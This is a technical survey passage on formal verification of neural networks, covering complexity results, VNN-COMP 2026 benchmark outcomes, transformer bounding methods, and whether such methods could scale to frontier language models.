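Many neurons in a trained network usually stay in one phase throughout the region being checked. A solver replaces each of these with a linear formula and needs to consider only the rest, which are called unstable. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, and the same argument works if only the number of unstable ReLUs is limited. With k unstable neurons, the solver has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs, which is about a million for a network with 300 ReLUs, of which 20 are unstable.

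The number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. The function f has two on [−1, 2], one on [0, 2] and none on [0.2, 0.8]. In the ACAS Xu experiments, proving that a network's advice stays constant around one input took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, but 14,560 seconds for changes of up to 0.1.

Solvers also discard most combinations of the unstable neurons without examining them separately. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network to prove the property about the "clear of conflict" score, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks, and they think the number of unstable neurons is what matters in practice.

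These successes might suggest that hard networks are rare and depend on exactly chosen weights. The simplex method has hard cases of this kind. It takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but polynomial expected time on any problem after small random changes to its numbers. Soltanalian tested whether the same is true of exact verification. In his model, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise then changes every weight and bias by a typical amount of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

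He proved that noise does not help in general. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every ReLU network, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

The proof uses another translation of 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause. When every input is 0 or 1, each true clause adds ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Rounding a fractional input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output on the box is therefore

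(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of true and false values leaves false.

Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment of values to the variables leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between these values is m/60 from each. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it almost always stays below m/60. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

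The theorem covers networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added. Soltanalian states that it does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on data. It also does not rule out fast exact methods for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons, special architectures or large margins that result from training. It is consistent with fast verification of monotone networks, whose exact range on a box takes only two evaluations to compute.

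It might also help to require that a network that runs repeatedly never increases the distance between two points. The Turing-machine construction multiplies a number by 4 whenever the tape moves, so tiny differences between inputs grow quickly. Bournez and colleagues believe that a network that meets this requirement could not reproduce their results for step counts that are written in binary or unlimited, but they have not proved this.

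Worst-case theorems therefore do not show whether a particular trained network is hard to verify, or at what size solvers begin to fail. A polynomial bound can be just as poor a guide to practice. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs can have about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, even though the number of regions grows only polynomially. A solver that succeeds on one network may also fail on a slightly larger one, because going from 20 to 40 unstable neurons raises the maximum number of linear programs from about a million to about a trillion.

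## How large a network exact verifiers have handled

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, provides the most systematic measurements of where solvers begin to fail. Its organisers run every verifier on the same queries, using cloud computers of equal cost.

### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reported on eight teams and 16 main sets of queries. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported on 13 verifiers and 24 main sets, with 3,373 queries in total. Each verifier could use at most one graphics processor. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout lost none.

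The winner, α-β-CROWN, answered 3,164 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on nine of the sets.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit (seconds) | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 1,029 | 20 of 21 |
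| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 177 of 200 |
| Image recognition (plain ReLU layers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 152 of 180 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 | 36 of 45 |
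| Image recognition (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to difficulty. α-β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG-16, although some of them allow only a single pixel to change. But it left 77 queries open on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The number of inputs is a better guide. On the seven sets with at most 30 inputs, α-β-CROWN answered 1,470 of 1,471 queries. Of the 209 queries it failed to answer correctly, 190 came from five sets of image classifiers, all with at least 784 inputs.

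Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. The slowest single proof by Reluplex in 2017 took 50 hours, whereas three verifiers have since answered every ACAS Xu query within 116 seconds. A second track of the competition included 50 claims that ACAS Xu networks are monotone, and four verifiers refuted all 50.

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude queries that a single pass of linear bounds could settle, so the percentages do not measure how often verification succeeds on ordinary queries. Konstantin Kaulen ran a less selective test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α-β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%), but the share reached 14.3% for one network.

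The selection of queries can also hide a verifier's errors. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The proposers of that set had removed every query for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "the property holds" could have scored the same. On two other sets, ACT lost points for ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

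One set consists of 100 random logical formulas translated into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much as in the NP-hardness proof in the previous section. Four verifiers solved all 100. The formulas have at most 100 variables, and specialised solvers handle random formulas of that size easily, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rule for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if its output came within a small tolerance of violating the property. x = 0 could therefore have counted as a counterexample to the true claim that g is nonnegative, because g(0) = 0. Under the new rule, a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if the computed output violates the property with no tolerance.

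### Incomplete bounds and small regions

Kaulen entered a verifier called SuperSimple in the competition to measure how much simple, incomplete methods can settle. It runs an attack and computes linear bounds, but never splits the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many proofs as the winner.

Most queries about images cover a tiny region around one picture. The transformer queries let each of 3,072 colour values change by up to 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a box fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the input space but still contains up to 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images with 8-bit colour values, too many to test one by one. Another set of queries lets a camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. Queries about control certificates instead cover the system's whole bounded state space, but they have only two to six inputs.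 α-β-CROWN answered all 12 of them.

### Dividing the memory between processors

Large networks may not fit in the memory of one graphics processor. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to α-β-CROWN and tested them on two 48 GB processors. They reported memory use but not running times.

Their first technique divides both the weights and the matrices of the bound computation between the processors. For a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. That network has about 1.07 billion weights, far more than any in the competition, but the experiment computed only one pass of incomplete bounds. In deeper networks, the technique uses plain interval arithmetic for some intermediate layers, which brings back the dependency effect. On a digit-recognition network with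 six layers, the final bounds were wider by more than 700 at each end.

The second technique divides only the stored weights and reassembles each matrix when the computation reaches it. The bounds stay identical, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But the technique saved no memory during branch and bound, where most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes α for every neuron in every subproblem. For one digit-recognition network, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. The technique also ran on a convolutional CIFAR-100 network, but there the bounds proved the property being checked before any split.

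### Accepting a gap

*E-Globe*, the February 2026 method that accepts a proved gap ε, takes its lower bounds from linear relaxations and its upper bounds from a nonlinear optimiser. The optimiser describes each unstable neuron, with input z and output y, by two nonnegative numbers p and q:

z = p − q, y = p, pq = 0

At least one of p and q must be zero, so this describes ReLU exactly without a binary variable. For the second neuron of f at x = 0.5, z = −0.5, so p = 0 and q = 0.5. Any solution corresponds to a real input, so the output there is an upper bound on the minimum. The search can stop before the gap shrinks to ε if either bound already settles the sign.

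In practice the optimiser allows pq to be nonzero, up to a limit between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, p could be about 0.000002 in the example, which would lower f by 0.000004. Evaluating the real network at the same input removes this error.

The experiments used classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new method's time to find an upper bound grew polynomially, while the time for mixed-integer programming grew exponentially with the number of binary variables. This comparison favours the new method, because its optimiser may stop at a local minimum, while the integer program finds the global one. Reusing the solution from the previous subproblem made the optimiser up to about ten times faster.

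### What changes in a transformer

Transformers are the design behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. In an attention layer, each token i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, all linear functions of its current vector. The layer scores every pair of tokens by the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, up to a constant factor. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ for one token into the weights

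e^(sⱼ)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

which are positive and sum to 1. The layer's output for that token is the average of the value vectors with these weights.

The first difficulty is that attention's dot products multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies its inputs only by constants. Fixing the phase of every ReLU therefore does not make the network linear. For n tokens with vectors of length m, the attention scores alone require n²m of these products per layer, which is a billion when n and m are both 1,000.

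Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, bound each product with planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid upper bounds are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. The smaller of the two bounds is always better, but this minimum is not linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU, as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and then apply the linear lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz. This gives the mixture (1 − α)a + αb, and the verifier can choose α to suit the query. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 1 everywhere, which is the exact maximum of qk.

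One of the two methods in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also mixes known linear bounds. The methods' advantage over earlier bounds grew with network depth.

Softmax makes every weight depend on every score. Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1, so that each weight lies between about 0.119 and 0.881. If both values are 1, the weighted average is always 1, but bounding the two weights separately gives a range of 0.238 to 1.762. A program can avoid this overestimate when the values are fixed numbers. Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's value, so the average is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. With n tokens, trying n + 1 cutoffs between these two groups finds the exact maximum. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) bases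 tighter transformer bounds on exact optimisation of softmax. In a real attention layer, however, the values vary along with the scores.

Softmax also contains the exponential function, so nobody knows whether exact verification of transformers always has a terminating procedure.

Many transformers also normalise each vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. Interval arithmetic gives wide bounds for this step when the deviation can be small. For example, dividing [−1, 1] by [0.1, 1] gives [−10, 10]. The competition's vision transformers avoid the problem by using batch normalisation, which divides by constants fixed after training. They also have only two or three layers and split each image into only 4 or 16 patches.

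A language model chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ different answers. To prove a claim about all of them, a verifier has to follow every choice that its bounds cannot exclude.

### The largest verified transformers

Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, including TinyBERT, whose developers released versions with about 14.5 and 67 million parameters. They tried to prove that the predicted sentiment stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by at most ε. Their new bounds are incomplete. In 1,400 tasks, the bounds usually proved this property for larger values of ε than the best earlier method did, but took longer.

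The competition's image-generating networks, which have up to 68 million parameters, include some vision transformers. Only five inputs vary in these networks, and the property to verify is that a second network can recover roughly the requested distance to a car from the generated image. Complete verifiers still leave many queries unresolved for transformers that classify whole images, even at about 75,000 parameters. Incomplete bounds may soon cover larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper that works towards bounds for large GPT models.

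A current language model can have a trillion parameters, about ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers and more than ten thousand times as many as TinyBERT. These proofs also cover only a class label or a single number from one pass through the network, whereas users of a language model care about long answers to any prompt.

### Behaviours without a formula

A faster verifier would not help with a behaviour that nobody can write as a formula. "The chatbot never gives harmful medical advice" is not a condition on numbers. The competition's sentence classifiers show how researchers replace such a requirement with one that a verifier can check:

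1. Collect questions of one kind, such as people asking whether they are talking to a machine.
2. Generate variants of each question by changing characters or words, or by asking a language model to rephrase it.
3. Turn every variant into a vector of 30 numbers with a separate network.
4. Take the smallest box that contains all the vectors for one question, and prove that a small classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

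The box only approximates "everything with this meaning". For example, if two variants have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which may represent an unrelated sentence or none at all. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. α-β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries and found counterexamples in 662 of them, but each counterexample is a vector, not a sentence that someone could type. The proofs also do not cover the network that produces the vectors.

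### Training networks that are easier to verify

One response is to change the network instead of the verifier. Kaulen's six classifiers were trained with a method that favors tight bounds. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α-β-CROWN certified 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but its certified share fell to 60.3% because the verifier timed out more than twice as often. If the property held in every case that timed out, the wider network would be more robust, at 74.6% against 72.6%. Verification time, rather than the network, may therefore limit the certified share. Both networks are also well below the 95% accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

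Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, trained a network to reconstruct images from radio signals while penalising its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. An upper limit on this constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5 for the largest decoder. The certified limit on the average error per pixel fell from above 1, which is useless for pixel values between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

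A better description of the input region also let the verifier certify more cases. The radio channel rotates all the transmitted symbols by the same unknown angle. Treating the symbols separately allows each a different angle, which is another form of the dependency effect. When Le and colleagues represented the shared rotation by two numbers, the verifier certified 192 cases instead of 19, with the same training and angles of up to 10 degrees. In tests with real radios, the worst error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. The guarantee assumes that the receiver corrects the signal's strength exactly and that the remaining rotation stays within the stated limit.

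### Networks built from small parts

A neural additive model computes F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a small network with one input. On a box, the inputs vary independently, so the minimum of F is b plus the sum of the minima of the fᵢ. For example, if f ranges from 0.25 to 1.25 on [0, 2] and g ranges from 0 to 1, then f(x₁) − g(x₂) on [0, 2]² has a minimum of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and a maximum of 1.25 − 0 = 1.25. Both are exact, and each additional input adds only one more function to check.

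*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find provable explanations. An explanation is a set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantees the model's decision however the others vary within the region. Suppose a decision is positive because F = 1.2, and varying the three inputs can lower F by at most 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Varying the first two lowers F by at most 0.7, so fixing the third is enough. Varying all three could lower F by 1.6 and change the decision, so the smallest possible explanation has one input.

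Finding the smallest explanation for an additive model takes a number of verification queries proportional to the number of inputs, but for general networks it can take exponentially many, and each query may be hard.

A purely additive model, however, cannot represent interactions, such as a medicine that is dangerous only for older patients. In November 2026 Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing even small groups of inputs to interact makes the general problem hard again, because parts that share an input can't be minimized separately. In one of their examples, two parts share an input that is either 0 or 1. The first part is −2 when the input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the second is 3 and then −2. Their sum is always 1, but adding their separate minima gives −4.

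The paper identifies two cases that remain manageable. One requires few overlaps between the interacting groups. The other accepts a stricter kind of explanation, in which a shared input may take a different value in each part. These explanations can be larger than necessary, but they are never wrong. On nine benchmarks, the paper's methods found smaller explanations than standard algorithms, often in less time, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

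### A verified part in an unverified system

A system can also wrap a large unverified network in a small verified component. The simplest example is clipping, where a program replaces the network's output y with min(max(y, 0), 1). If y is a number, the result lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network computes. The proof covers only the two comparisons and does not show that the result is a good answer.

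The sentence classifiers have a similar purpose. Their designers suggest using verified models to filter the inputs to a larger system. A proof can show that the filter recognises every vector in a box, but it doesn't cover what the larger system does with the inputs it receives. The allocation mechanism of Dehghan and colleagues has a stronger guarantee, because the required property, that no owner gains by lying, depends only on the small monotone network and the payment rule.

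### Proofs based on how the network works

A proof may need fewer cases if researchers understand how the network computes its answer. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a program can measure the exact accuracy by running them all. These transformers typically give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof that uses this mechanism can treat many inputs together and establish a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation.

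Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more accurate account of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small errors that arise when the account does not match the weights exactly. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and together the errors can make the final bound very loose.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) turns explanations of parts of a transformer into claims that a solver can check, such as the claim that a small circuit computes the same function as the full model on a given task. The claims apply to a finite set of inputs and a chosen set of possible outputs, so they do not extend to the model's behaviour on other text.

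### Whether engineering can reach frontier models

Recent progress suggests that engineering will keep extending what verifiers can handle. Two people built Vibecheck in two months with an AI programming tool, and it came second in 2026 with 3,108 answers and no penalties. Davis and Wu found that learned lemmas let Marabou prove about a third more properties on some networks. Checking is also getting faster. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves incomplete bounds for a network without revealing its weights. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, creating a proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. An earlier system of this kind could handle only about 100 parameters.

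Memory alone does not rule out verifying much larger networks. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, bounding a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights took 4.6 GB of memory, about 50 times the size of the weights. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion 32-bit weights would need about 200 terabytes, which a large data centre has. The ratio may be quite different for a language model, but the work in one pass of linear bounds grows only polynomially with network size.

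The stronger objection is that the bounds would probably be too wide to prove anything. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and correcting them by splitting takes a lot of computation. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more. Complete verifiers already time out on transformers with two or three layers and input regions of ±1/255. Training could make a much larger model easier to bound. No theorem rules this out, but the models trained this way so far are small and lose accuracy.

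The evidence supports optimism about verifying components with few inputs, even when the network has millions of parameters. It does not yet support optimism about frontier language models, because no result so far suggests that bounds would stay tight through so many attention layers. Even a successful proof of the usual kind would show only that small changes to the vectors representing one prompt leave the next token unchanged.
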